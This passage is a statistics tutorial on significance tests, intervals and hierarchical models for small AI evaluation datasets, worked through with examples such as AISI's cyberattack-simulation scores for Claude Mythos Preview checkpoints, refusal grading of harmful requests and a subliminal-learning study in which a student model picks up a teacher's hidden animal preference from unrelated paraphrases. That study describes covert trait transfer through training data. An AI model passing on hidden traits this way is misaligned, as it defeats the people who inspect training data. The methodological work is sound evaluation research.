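With ten runs per group and a 5% threshold, Fisher's exact test has an actual false positive rate of 1.3% if both true rates are 50%, and 0.8% if both are 20%, averaged over all possible totals. For Barnard's test, the rate is at most 4.2%. The uncorrected chi-squared test rejects the same tables as Barnard's at this sample size, so its false positive rate also stays below 5%, even though its p-value of 0.025 is too low.

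Berkson (1978) calculated the actual rates for one-sided tests at a nominal 5%, and Yates reprints some of his results:

| Runs per group | Chi-squared, true rates 50% | Fisher, true rates 50% | Chi-squared, true rates 20% | Fisher, true rates 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 5.1% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.0% | 2.9% |
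| 100 | 5.2% | 3.8% | 5.0% | 3.5% |

Fisher's test is still conservative with 200 runs per group. When both groups have a true rate of 50%, its actual false positive rate is 4.0%. The lower false positive rate reduces the test's power, so it misses more real differences.

With three runs per group, a two-sided Fisher's test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level. The most extreme outcome is three successes against none. There are 20 ways to choose three runs out of six, so the one-sided p-value for that outcome is 1/20 and the two-sided one is 0.10. With four runs per group, four successes against none gives a two-sided p-value of 0.029, but no other result is significant. Adding runs of only the cheaper model also helps. Three successes in three runs against none in ten gives a p-value below 0.01 under either two-sided rule.

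For rare behaviour, the number of events matters more than the number of runs. If one model misbehaves in five of 100 runs and another in none of 100, Fisher's test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.059, so a safety evaluator would report no significant difference at the 0.05 level. With six events against none, the p-value is 0.029.

### The dispute over fixing the margins

Some experiments fix both margins (the row and column totals) by design. In an experiment Fisher described, a woman claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. She was given eight cups, told that four were of each kind, and asked to pick out the four with milk first. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right. But an evaluator who gives two models ten runs each fixes only the row totals, and statisticians have long disagreed about whether the test should treat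 the total number of successes as fixed too.

Barnard's original argument used three successes in three runs against none in three. If both true rates are 50%, the probability of this table is 1/64, and at any other shared rate it is lower. Fisher's test gives it a probability of 1/20. Yates shows that 1/64 is the product of 20/64, the probability of exactly three successes in six runs at a 50% rate, and 1/20, the probability that all three then fall in the first group. The disagreement is about whether a p-value should include the factor 20/64.

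Yates argues that it does not, because the total number of successes shows how sensitive the experiment was and almost nothing about which group is better. He gives the example of a card game in which someone deals five cards face down from each of two packs, and players bet on whether the first hand has at least three more red cards than the second. If each card is equally likely to be red or black, the probability that it does is 5.5%. The dealer then shuffles the ten cards together and turns them over, so the players see how many are red but not which pack each came from. If five are red, the probability rises to 10.3%. If four or six are red, it is 2.4%, and if only one or two are, it is zero. A player who uses this information will win money from one who keeps betting as if the probability were 5.5%. Yates thinks a researcher who ignores the margins makes the same mistake.

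Yates's opponents argue that if a 5% threshold is meant to limit how often a test gives a false positive in repeated studies, Fisher's test is too cautious. Its false positive rate is well below 5%, and it misses real effects as a result. Unconditional tests also keep the rate below 5% but get closer to it. Yates replies that the problem is the use of fixed thresholds, and that researchers should report and interpret the actual p-value. Berkson had imagined a drug trial in which 30 of 35 patients were cured on a new treatment and 24 of 35 on the old one. The one-sided p-value is 0.044 with the uncorrected chi-squared test and 0.077 with Fisher's, and Berkson thought that Fisher's test would discard a real finding. Yates considers the Fisher result, about one in 13, "by no means negligible evidence" for the new treatment.

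Barnard had abandoned his test by 1949 and sided with Fisher. In the published discussion of Yates's paper, he calculated how much information is in the table's totals in the case of three successes against none. For a plausible size of difference, the contents of the table carried almost 14 times as much information as the totals. The totals therefore carry some information, but ignoring it loses little.

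The unconditional approach usually suits AI evaluation better. A developer who tests every new version for an increase in harmful behaviour applies the same rule many times and needs to know how often it will raise false alarms or miss a real increase. Each run is also a fresh random draw, and the design doesn't fix how many runs will succeed. Yates's argument is more persuasive for someone interpreting a single finished experiment. His practical warning applies in either case, because two sets of runs with only one or two successes in total can't show much about which model is better.

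### What statistical reviews recommend

Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake (2009), in *Recommended tests for association in 2×2 tables*, conclude that the traditional Fisher test "should practically never be used". They prefer unconditional tests, which keep the false positive rate at or below the stated level and are generally more powerful in small and moderate samples. These tests once took too much computing to be practical, but software now makes them usable. They also recommend the mid-p version of Fisher's test, which is easy to calculate and gives about the same results as an unconditional test. Unlike an exact test, the mid-p version does not guarantee that the false positive rate stays at or below the stated level.

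One of their examples is a trial of the drug epinephrine in children with cardiac arrest. One of the 34 children given a high dose survived for 24 hours, compared with seven of the 34 given the standard dose. Fisher's two-sided p-value is 0.054, the mid-p value is 0.030 and the uncorrected chi-squared p-value is 0.024. A researcher who used Fisher's test with the 0.05 threshold would have reported no significant difference in survival.

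After a large comparison of tests, Campbell (2007) instead recommends a chi-squared statistic multiplied by $(N-1)/N$, where $N$ is the total number of observations, if every expected count is at least 1, and Fisher's test otherwise. Upton had preferred the same statistic in a 1982 comparison, but Yates objected that the adjustment had no sound theoretical basis. Cochran's older rule allows the ordinary chi-squared test on a two-by-two table only if all the expected counts are at least 5. *Against the systematic use of Fisher's exact test* still recommends Fisher's test for tables that fail Cochran's rule.

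These rules lead to opposite conclusions at the 0.05 level when comparing 4 of 10 runs with 0 of 10. The smallest expected count is 2, so Campbell's rule selects the adjusted chi-squared test, which gives a p-value of 0.029. Cochran's rule selects Fisher's test, which gives 0.087. An evaluator who tries several tests and reports the most convenient one will have a false positive rate above the nominal rate of any of them.

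Barnard's or Boschloo's test, chosen before anyone sees the results, is a reasonable default for comparing two small sets of independent runs. Both are in SciPy. Fisher's test is a safe option for an evaluator who would rather miss a difference than claim a false one, but the opposite preference may be better when testing whether a new model is more dangerous than an old one.

### Intervals for the difference and the Bayesian comparison

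The textbook interval for the difference between two success rates adds the two estimated variances:

$$(\hat p_A-\hat p_B)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A)}{N_A}+\frac{\hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)}{N_B}}$$

For 4 of 10 against 0 of 10, the Wald interval for the difference runs from 10 to 70 percentage points. The older model adds nothing to the interval's width because its observed rate is zero. Newcombe's hybrid score interval (1998) avoids this problem by combining the Wilson limits for the two models, and it runs from 4 to 69 points. It excludes zero, which agrees with Barnard's test but not with Fisher's.

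Bowyer and colleagues also simulated pairs of models, drawing the two true rates independently from a uniform distribution. In small sets, the textbook interval for the difference between the rates had coverage far below the target. With three items per model, this interval has zero width in a quarter of such datasets. They also tested intervals for the *odds ratio*, which is one model's odds of success divided by the other's. Intervals derived from Fisher's test always reached the target coverage but were much too wide in small sets. Bayesian intervals came close to the target for both measures at every size, although the prior again matched the distribution of the true rates, which favours the Bayesian method.

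In the Bayesian method, the evaluator starts from uniform priors, draws thousands of success rates for each model from its posterior distribution, and subtracts the second model's rates from the first's. The middle 95% of the differences is a 95% credible interval. The share of draws in which the first model has the higher rate is the probability that it is better, given the data and the priors. If the first model succeeds in 4 of 10 runs and the second in 0 of 10, the posteriors are Beta(5, 7) and Beta(1, 11), and the probability that the first model is better is 98.2%.

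Altham (1969) found priors under which a Bayesian analysis reproduces Fisher's test. As Bowyer and colleagues describe her result, one model has the prior Beta(1, 0), which piles up its weight near a success rate of 100%, and the other has Beta(0, 1), which piles it up near 0%. To match Fisher's one-sided p-value in the example, the older model must have the favourable prior and the new model the unfavourable one. The posteriors are then Beta(4, 7) for the new model and Beta(1, 10) for the older one. The probability that the older model is better is

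$$\frac{7\times8\times9\times10}{17\times18\times19\times20}=0.043,$$

which is exactly Fisher's one-sided p-value. With uniform priors, the same probability is 0.018. In Bayesian terms, Fisher's test starts from an extreme assumption against the difference that the data suggest, which helps to explain its caution. Few evaluators would choose those priors deliberately. Yates would not accept the comparison as a criticism, since he did not regard a p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true.

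### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then tested a newer *checkpoint*, a version of the same model saved later in its development, and reports that it completed the attack in 6 of 10. The success rate doubled, but the p-value is 0.37 with Fisher's two-sided test, 0.26 with Barnard's test and 0.18 with the uncorrected chi-squared test, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

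Newcombe's interval for the improvement runs from minus 12 to plus 60 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight decline to a very large gain. With uniform priors, the probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate is 90%. These priors treat the two checkpoints as unrelated, although they are versions of the same model and probably have similar abilities. A prior that reflected this would shrink the estimated difference.

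For a significant improvement over 3 of 10 at the 0.05 level, the newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes in ten attempts under Fisher's test, or eight under Barnard's. Ten attempts per checkpoint can therefore establish only very large improvements. The tests also assume that AISI ran both checkpoints under the same conditions, since a change in the attack software or the token budget could produce a difference.

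AISI says that later versions of a model can change its estimates of frontier capabilities even without a new release. The better evidence for this comes from its other simulation, "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, no model had done so before, including the earlier version of Mythos Preview. The three successes show that the newer checkpoint can complete the attack, without any significance test. Showing that it is more likely to do so than the earlier one does require a test, and against a hypothetical 0 of 10 for the earlier checkpoint, Fisher's p-value would be 0.21.

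OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint. Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from minus 36 to plus 36 percentage points, so the equal scores do not show that the two models are equally capable.

### More than two groups

Freeman and Halton extended Fisher's test to tables with more rows or columns in 1951. The margins stay fixed, and the software lists every table that fits them. It adds the probabilities of all those that are no more probable than the observed table. With three groups and a pass-or-fail outcome, the probability of each table is

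$$P(a,b,c)=\frac{\binom{n_1}{a}\binom{n_2}{b}\binom{n_3}{c}}{\binom{N}{a+b+c}},$$

where $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ are the group sizes, $N$ is their sum, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of events.

In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. Some of the designs were physically impossible because the load would collapse the beam or the speed would burst the disk. A model missed an impossible design if it accepted it or returned no usable answer.

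In one comparison of three groups of impossible designs, the misses were 3 of 8, 5 of 20 and 1 of 24, with a p-value of 0.032. Nine misses can be divided among groups of these sizes in 54 ways, each giving a different table. The observed table has a probability of 0.0057. The p-value is the sum of the probabilities of the 30 tables, including the observed one, that are no more probable than the observed table.

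The uncorrected chi-squared test gives 0.050 for the same data, so an exact test does not always produce the larger p-value. Chi-squared ranks the possible tables by their distance from the expected counts, while the Freeman-Halton test ranks them by probability. These rankings can differ when a table has many cells, and neither is obviously the right one.

A significant result for three groups doesn't show which of them differ. Fisher's test on each pair gives p-values of 0.039 for 3 of 8 against 1 of 24, 0.077 for 5 of 20 against 1 of 24, and 0.65 for 3 of 8 against 5 of 20. Only the first is below 0.05, and these values aren't corrected for making three comparisons.

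The choice of test matters less when the difference is large. In the main set of problems, Claude Opus 5 rejected 1 of 20 impossible beams and 9 of 18 impossible disks. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.0025, the uncorrected chi-squared test 0.0017 and the Yates-corrected version 0.0055.

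## Shared test items and repeated answers

Statistical tests that compare two separate sets of runs assume that every result is independent of the others, but evaluations often break this assumption. When two models answer the same questions, both tend to fail the hard ones, and an analysis that ignores this overlap usually misses real differences between the models. When one model answers the same question twenty times, its answers tend to be alike, and treating them as independent makes chance differences look real.

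### McNemar's test

Suppose two models each attempt the same 30 items once:

| | Older model succeeds | Older model fails |
|---|---|---|
| New model succeeds | 12 | 7 |
| New model fails | 1 | 10 |

The new model solves 19 items and the older one 13. A *discordant pair* is an item on which one model succeeds and the other fails, and there are eight of these. Only they carry information about which model is better. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both models solve an item, $p_{10}$ that only the new one does, and $p_{01}$ that only the older one does. The difference between their success rates is then

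$$(p_{11}+p_{10})-(p_{11}+p_{01})=p_{10}-p_{01}.$$

Items that both models solve raise both scores equally and cancel out, while items that neither solves add nothing to either score.

If the models are equally good, each discordant pair is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's exact test calculates how often eight tosses would split at least as unevenly as seven to one, in either direction:

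$$2\times\frac{\binom{8}{7}+\binom{8}{8}}{2^8}=\frac{18}{256}=0.070.$$

The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which gives 10/256, or 0.039. The approximate version uses a chi-squared curve. With $b$ pairs in favour of one model and $c$ in favour of the other, the statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{36}{8}=4.5,$$

with a p-value of 0.034. A continuity correction subtracts one from the difference before squaring it, which lowers the statistic to 3.125 and raises the p-value to 0.077. As with separate runs, the choice of method decides whether the result falls below 0.05. But ignoring the pairing would cost more than any of these choices. The uncorrected chi-squared test for separate groups gives 0.12 for 19 of 30 against 13 of 30.

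The exact test needs at least six discordant pairs to reach significance at the 0.05 level, and the mid-p version needs at least five. If two models disagree on only four of 1,000 items, neither version can give a significant result. The p-value doesn't depend on how many items the models agree on. A seven-to-one split gives an exact p-value of 0.070 whether the set has 30 items (a difference of 20 percentage points) or 1,000 (a difference of 0.6 points).

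Arawjo compared these tests on simulated results and on samples from real benchmarks. On the simulated data, the average false positive rate was 1.0% for the exact test and 1.9% for the mid-p version, so both were conservative. The mid-p version detected more of the real differences, with an average power of 33% compared with 28% for the exact test. He recommends it for pass-or-fail scores, as Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake did in 2014.

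With exactly eight discordant pairs, a seven-to-one split is significant under the mid-p version, although equally good models produce a split at least that uneven 7.0% of the time. The mid-p version's highest false positive rate in any of Arawjo's simulated settings was 7.7%. These simulated rates are imprecise because he ran only 300 datasets per setting. The exact test's rate reached 5.3% in one setting by chance, since its true rate never exceeds 5%.

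### Permutation tests for graded scores

Unlike McNemar's test, a *sign-flip permutation test* works for scores with more than two values, such as marks out of ten. The evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each item. If the two models are interchangeable, their scores on any item were just as likely to have been swapped, which would reverse the sign of the difference. The software tries every combination of signs and counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one.

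Suppose the differences on six items are 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and −1, which add up to 12. There are $2^6=64$ combinations of signs. Only three give a total of 12 or more, the one with all six positive and the two with a single difference of size 1 negative. Another three give −12 or less, so the p-value is 6/64, or 0.094. A test based only on which model scored higher on each item gives 0.22 for five wins and one loss. The permutation test is more sensitive here because the new model won by large margins and lost by a small one.

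With pass-or-fail scores, every paired difference is 1, 0 or −1. Changing the sign of a zero has no effect, so only the discordant pairs (one pass and one fail) affect the permutation test, and it gives the same p-value as McNemar's exact test. Arawjo's results for the two tests on pass-or-fail data are identical throughout.

The number of sign combinations doubles with each item. The *evalci* package by Chandrahas tries every combination for up to 12 items (4,096 combinations) and a random sample of them for larger sets. For McNemar's test, it uses the exact calculation for fewer than 25 discordant pairs and the corrected chi-squared approximation for 25 or more. The switch makes little difference. For 18 pairs against 7, the exact p-value is 0.043 and the corrected approximation gives 0.046. The uncorrected approximation gives 0.028, close to the mid-p value of 0.029. A cut-off of 25 saved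 work when people did the calculation by hand, but a computer can find the exact value at any realistic size.

All these tests require results for each item, but developers often publish only totals. Chandrahas compared nine models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 exam questions, with only their overall scores available, and so had to treat the results as independent. A paired analysis would have been more sensitive if the same questions tend to be hard for every model.

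### Intervals for a paired difference

The textbook interval for a paired difference has the same fault as the Wald interval for a single rate. When two models agree on every item, its width is zero. The *Bonett-Price interval* avoids this by adding one discordant pair in each direction before applying the textbook formula. With $b$ and $c$ discordant pairs among $N$ items, the adjusted rates are

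$$\tilde p_{10}=\frac{b+1}{N+2},\qquad \tilde p_{01}=\frac{c+1}{N+2},$$

and the 95% interval is

$$(\tilde p_{10}-\tilde p_{01})\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p_{10}+\tilde p_{01}-(\tilde p_{10}-\tilde p_{01})^2}{N+2}}.$$

When two models differ on eight of 30 items, seven in one direction and one in the other, the Bonett-Price interval for the difference between their rates runs from 0.5 to 37 percentage points. It excludes zero, which agrees with the mid-p value. An interval that ignored the pairing would run from about −5 to 45 points. If the models agreed on all 30 items, the Bonett-Price interval would extend about 9 points either side of zero.

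Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for the same problem. It gives each of the two AI models a success rate and adds a correlation between their results on the same item. The software draws 10,000 combinations of these three values from the prior, weights each by how well it fits the data, and computes the interval from the weighted draws. In their simulations, the method's intervals had close to the stated coverage at every set size, while intervals from the central limit theorem and the bootstrap fell well short in small sets.

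Arawjo compared this Bayesian method with Bonett-Price on simulated data and prefers Bonett-Price for its worst-case coverage and speed. Both methods had average coverage above 97%, but the lowest coverage in any setting was 91.7% for Bonett-Price and 89.0% for the Bayesian intervals. Each Bonett-Price calculation took 0.07 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 for the Bayesian method. He did not choose a modified version of an interval by May and Johnson, which was narrower and performed better on average, because its coverage fell to 80% in one setting.

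The difference in worst-case coverage is weak evidence. With 300 datasets per setting, the measured coverage of a method whose true coverage is 90% would often be two points higher or lower by chance. Speed hardly matters either, since five milliseconds is negligible compared with the time it takes to run a model. A stronger objection to the Bayesian method is that it performed worse beyond about 125 items in Arawjo's tests, probably because very few of the 10,000 random draws fit a large dataset well, so the interval depends on a handful of them. Bowyer and colleagues' favourable results come from data simulated with the same priors that their method assumes.

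When each item is run once and scored pass or fail, Bonett-Price is easier to defend because it needs no prior and works for evaluation sets of any size. The Bayesian method is worth the extra work when a decision depends on the probability that one model is better.

### How much repeated runs are worth

An evaluator with only ten prompts can collect 200 results by running each prompt twenty times. Those results give much less information about how the model behaves on similar prompts than one result from each of 200 different prompts would.

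The *within-item correlation*, $\rho$, measures how alike the results on one item are. It is zero if every item has the same success rate, and one if the model always succeeds on some items and always fails on the rest. For pass-or-fail results, it equals the variance of the items' true success rates divided by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the overall rate. If a single result has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $m$ runs on one item has variance

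$$\frac{1}{m^2}\left[m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right].$$

If the runs were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. The factor in brackets, $1+(m-1)\rho$, is the *design effect*. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would provide the same information. For ten prompts with twenty runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is $1+19\times0.5=10.5$, so the 200 runs provide about as much information as 19 independent ones.

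Further runs of the same prompts would add almost nothing to the effective sample size, which approaches the number of prompts divided by $\rho$ (a limit of 20 in this example) as $m$ grows. The table gives the effective sample size for ten prompts.

| Runs per prompt | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18.2 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
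| 20 | 69.0 | 19.0 | 13.1 |
| No limit | 100 | 20 | 13.3 |

Repeated answers to the same item are often highly correlated. Arawjo ran six mostly small models five times on each of nine benchmarks and found a median within-item correlation of about 0.75. METR's GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of one group of tasks and always failed on another third. If it succeeded half the time on the rest, the correlation was about 0.67.

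Ignoring the correlation makes error bars much too narrow. If a model succeeds in half of the 200 runs, the textbook confidence interval extends 7 points either side of 50%. With the effective sample size, it extends 22 points either side. If an evaluator tested two equally good models on separate sets of ten such prompts and treated every run as independent, the difference between them would be significant at the 5% level about 55% of the time.

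### Clustered standard errors

Miller recommends *clustered standard errors* for related results. A cluster can be several questions about one passage of text or many runs of one prompt. Chandrahas cites him for the finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as ordinary ones. As Bowyer and colleagues write the formula, for $N$ results $y_{i,t}$ in $T$ clusters with overall average $\bar y$, it adds the products of deviations within each cluster to the ordinary variance:

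$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}(y_{i,t}-\bar y)(y_{j,t}-\bar y)}.$$

When a model does well on one passage and badly on another, the deviations within each cluster tend to have the same sign, so the products are positive and the standard error grows. The method does not require an estimate of $\rho$ or any assumption about how the success rates vary.

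The clustered standard error needs many clusters to be reliable. If every cluster has the same number of results, the formula depends almost entirely on how far the cluster averages are from one another. With five prompts as the clusters, it estimates that spread from five numbers, however many times each prompt was run. It also underestimates the spread slightly, because it measures deviations from the observed average instead of the true one. The usual multiplier of 1.96 doesn't correct for either problem. Even if the cluster averages follow a normal curve, a nominal 95% interval covers the true average about 75% of the time with three clusters, 85% with five, 90% with ten and 94% with fifty.

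A t-interval on the item averages, with a multiplier of 2.26 for ten items, corrects this when the averages are roughly normal. Averages for AI models often are not, because many items have a success rate of 0% or 100%. Chandrahas's package uses a *cluster bootstrap*, which draws whole items at random and keeps all the runs of each item together. This accounts for the correlation between runs of the same item, but with ten items it can only resample the same ten averages, so its intervals also tend to be too narrow.

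Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered data with an average within-cluster correlation of about 0.6. In small datasets, intervals from both ordinary and clustered standard errors fell short of their stated coverage. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster reached the stated coverage at every dataset size, although the data again came from the distribution that this model assumes.

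### Hierarchical models

A *hierarchical model* describes the variation between items and the variation between runs separately. In Bowyer and colleagues' version, the model under test has an overall success rate $\theta$, each item has its own rate drawn from a distribution around $\theta$, and each run succeeds with its item's rate:

$$\theta_t\sim\text{Beta}\left(d\theta,\;d(1-\theta)\right),\qquad y_{i,t}\sim\text{Bernoulli}(\theta_t).$$

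The value $d$ controls how much the items differ, and the within-item correlation is $1/(1+d)$. The software estimates $d$ along with $\theta$. If the items appear to differ a lot, the width of the interval for $\theta$ depends mainly on the number of items. If they appear to be alike, repeating an item adds almost as much information as testing a new one.

The hierarchical model also improves the estimates for single items. Suppose the overall rate is 50% and $d$ is 1, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. If an AI model fails an item five times out of five, its observed rate on that item is 0%, but the hierarchical estimate is $0.5/6$, or about 8%, because the AI model does fairly well on the other items. After a single failure, the estimate would be 25%.

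Many researchers use a version on the log-odds scale, the *generalized linear mixed model*:

$$\ln\frac{P(y_{ij}=1)}{1-P(y_{ij}=1)}=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{model}}+u_i,\qquad u_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_u^2).$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the result of run $j$ on item $i$. The *random intercept* $u_i$ represents how easy the item is for every model, and $\beta_{\text{model}}$ is the advantage of one model over another. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a random intercept for each prompt because it ran the same prompts repeatedly under different search settings. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) adds a second level, with intercepts for 428 items and for the nine subtests that contain them.

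A random intercept assumes that the gap between two models, in log-odds, is the same on every item. This is often false, because one model may be better at chemistry and another at law. *TRIAGE* (2024), a benchmark on medical decisions in mass-casualty events, posed each question nine times with different prompts and syntax. Its analysis includes *random slopes*, which let the gap between models vary from question to question. Without them, the analysis would treat repeated answers to one unusual question as evidence about questions in general.

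The choice of analysis can change a p-value greatly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers by people and by AI models. It tested the difference in correctness between the top-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2 in two ways. Comparing per-paper averages gave a p-value of 0.046, while a mixed model of the individual review comments gave one below 0.001. The study attributes this to the mixed model's greater power. But that model has a random intercept for each paper and no random slopes, so the smaller p-value is reliable only if GPT-5.2's disadvantage is about the same on every paper. The 0.046 figure is safer because comparing averages doesn't require that assumption.

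HiBayES, a software framework that AISI released in 2025, fits Bayesian hierarchical models to evaluation results, including results from very small test sets. At NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues use mixed models to estimate generalized accuracy, an AI model's performance on the wider universe of similar items. Arawjo notes that the NIST researchers cover only pass-or-fail data and warn that very small benchmarks limit what any frequentist method can do. With ten prompts, even a hierarchical model has only ten data points for estimating how much prompts differ, and a Bayesian version relies on its prior to make up for the missing data.

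Hierarchical models can also compare systems that have attempted different items. An *item response model* gives each system an ability and each item a difficulty, so success on a hard item counts for more. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated eight security products and six types of attack, with a third of the combinations missing. Some products faced mainly easy attacks. Ranking the products by average score gave a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, while the item response model recovered the true ranking perfectly. This is weak evidence for the method, because Kang generated the data from the same model used to analyse them. Average scores are still misleading when some systems face easier items, but an evaluator can avoid this by giving every system the same items.

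### Fifty questions with 200 answers each

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, used a design that handles both shared items and repeated answers. They studied *subliminal learning*, in which a model acquires a trait by training on another model's outputs that are unrelated to the trait. They instructed a "teacher" copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. They then trained a "student" copy on 10,000 of the paraphrases and tested whether it came to prefer the same animal. They trained a control student on paraphrases from a teacher without the instruction.

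Each student answered 50 questions, such as a request to name its favourite animal in one word, 200 times each. That makes 10,000 answers per student, but Gisler and colleagues did not treat them as 10,000 independent observations. For each question $j$, they calculated the share of answers that named the animal and subtracted the control student's share:

$$d_j=p_{\text{trait},j}-p_{\text{control},j}.$$

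They then ran a t-test on the 50 differences. Averaging within each question removes the problem of repeated answers, and subtracting one student's average from the other's removes the differences between questions that affect both students equally.

| Teacher's animal | Average difference in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | below 0.001 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | below 0.001 |
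| Owl | +3.6 | 0.131 |
| Elephant | +2.6 | 0.002 |
| Wolf | +2.1 | 0.026 |

The owl difference is larger than the wolf difference but not significant, because it varies much more between questions. The p-values imply that the standard deviation of the difference across questions is about 17 percentage points for owls and about 6.5 for wolves. A small increase on most questions is stronger evidence of a general preference than a large increase on some questions and no increase, or a decrease, on others.

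Another of their comparisons shows the effect of counting answers instead of questions. A student trained on neutral paraphrases of sentences critical of dolphins named dolphins in 34.4% of its answers, compared with 31.8% for the original model. Treating each set of 10,000 answers as independent would give a p-value of about 0.0001, which would look like strong evidence that training on neutral text about dolphins made the model like them more. Analysing the results by question gives a p-value of 0.127. The standard error is about 2.5 times as large, so each set of 10,000 answers carried about as much information for this comparison as 1,600 independent ones.

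Two hundred answers per question was more than enough. Random variation between answers can account for a standard deviation of at most 5 points in each question's difference, and the owl differences had a standard deviation of about 17. If the average had stayed at 3.6 points, more answers to the same 50 questions would not have brought the p-value below 0.05, but using about 85 questions with the same spread would have.

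Many of the 50 questions ask for the same thing in different words, so the answers to different questions may be correlated too. The paper describes only one student for each combination of animal and type of sentence. Training a model again on the same data can give a somewhat different result, and adding questions or answers would not show how different. For the claim that this kind of training transmits a preference, each training run therefore counts as one independent observation. Having only one run per combination matters mainly for the three small effects, because the dolphin and eagle effects are large and appeared again in students trained on sentences critical of those animals.

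### More runs or more items

The variance of an average over $n$ items with $m$ runs each has two parts:

$$\frac{\rho\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{nm}.$$

Extra runs of the same items reduce only the term containing $m$, while new items reduce both terms. If new items take no effort to write, then with a fixed number of runs it is best to run as many items as possible once each.

Good items are often expensive. If writing an item costs as much as $c$ runs, the number of runs per item that gives the most precision for the money is

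$$m=\sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

When an item costs as much as 100 runs, this gives 30 runs per item at a correlation of 0.1, ten at 0.5 and about six at 0.75. A pilot with a few runs per item is enough for a rough estimate of the correlation. If runs are also expensive, a hierarchical model can produce better estimates from a few runs. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), such a model's estimates from five trials per task were close to those from 80 trials.

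More runs are the right choice when the claim concerns only the items in the set. The choice of items then adds no variance, so enough runs can make the margin of error as small as needed. For ten prompts with twenty runs each, a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same prompt and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 5 points for those ten prompts and about 22 points for prompts like them. A developer who has found one prompt that sometimes makes a model leak a password should run it many more times to learn how often it causes a leak. To learn how often users' prompts in general would cause one, the developer needs more prompts.

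## What is lost when outcomes are merged into fewer categories

Evaluators can also lose information in how they record outcomes after the runs are finished. Many grade outputs on an ordered scale and then merge the grades into two categories, such as pass and fail. Statisticians call this *coarsening*, or *dichotomising* when only two categories remain. It can lose almost no information or hide a difference completely, depending on where the scale is divided.

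Suppose an evaluator sends harmful requests to two versions of a model. Each version gets 20 different requests, and a grader sorts the outputs into three grades:

| Version | Refuses | Partly complies | Complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 13 | 2 |

If the evaluator counts only full compliance and merges the other two grades, both versions score 2 of 20 and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 1. If the evaluator instead counts refusals and merges the other two grades, the counts are 14 and 5 of 20, with a p-value of 0.010. A rank test on all three grades gives a p-value of 0.015. If the evaluator published only the compliance rates, readers could not tell that the versions refused at different rates.

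### Rank tests for ordered grades

The *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test* compares every output from one group with every output from the other, which makes 400 pairs here. Version B's output is more compliant in 218 pairs, version A's is more compliant in 56, and the other 126 are ties. Counting each tie as half, B is ahead in 281 pairs, or 70%. If the versions behaved alike, the expected share would be 50%.

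Software gets the same result from ranks. It lines up all 40 outputs from least to most compliant and gives tied outputs the average of the ranks they occupy. The 19 refusals take up ranks 1 to 19, so each gets a rank of 10. The 17 partly compliant outputs get 28 each, and the four compliant ones get 38.5. Version A's ranks add up to 329 and version B's to 491, while the expected sum is 410 for each. If there is no real difference, the standard deviation of either sum is

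$$\sqrt{\frac{n_An_B}{12}\left[(N+1)-\frac{\sum_i(t_i^3-t_i)}{N(N-1)}\right]},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the group sizes, $N$ is their total and $t_i$ is the number of outputs with grade $i$. In the example it is 33.4. The observed sums are 81 away from 410, or 2.43 standard deviations, which gives the p-value of 0.015. The term with $t_i$ corrects for ties, and leaving it out would raise the p-value to 0.028.

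That calculation uses a normal curve. An exact version counts every way of dividing the 40 grades between the two groups, as Fisher's test does when there are only two grades. It gives 0.018 and is more reliable when there are fewer outputs or the grades are very uneven.

The ranks also determine how far apart the grades are. In this dataset, a refusal is 18 ranks below partial compliance, which is 10.5 ranks below full compliance. An evaluator who scored the grades 0, 1 and 2 and compared averages would treat the two steps as equal. Neither spacing measures how much more harm a fully compliant output could do.

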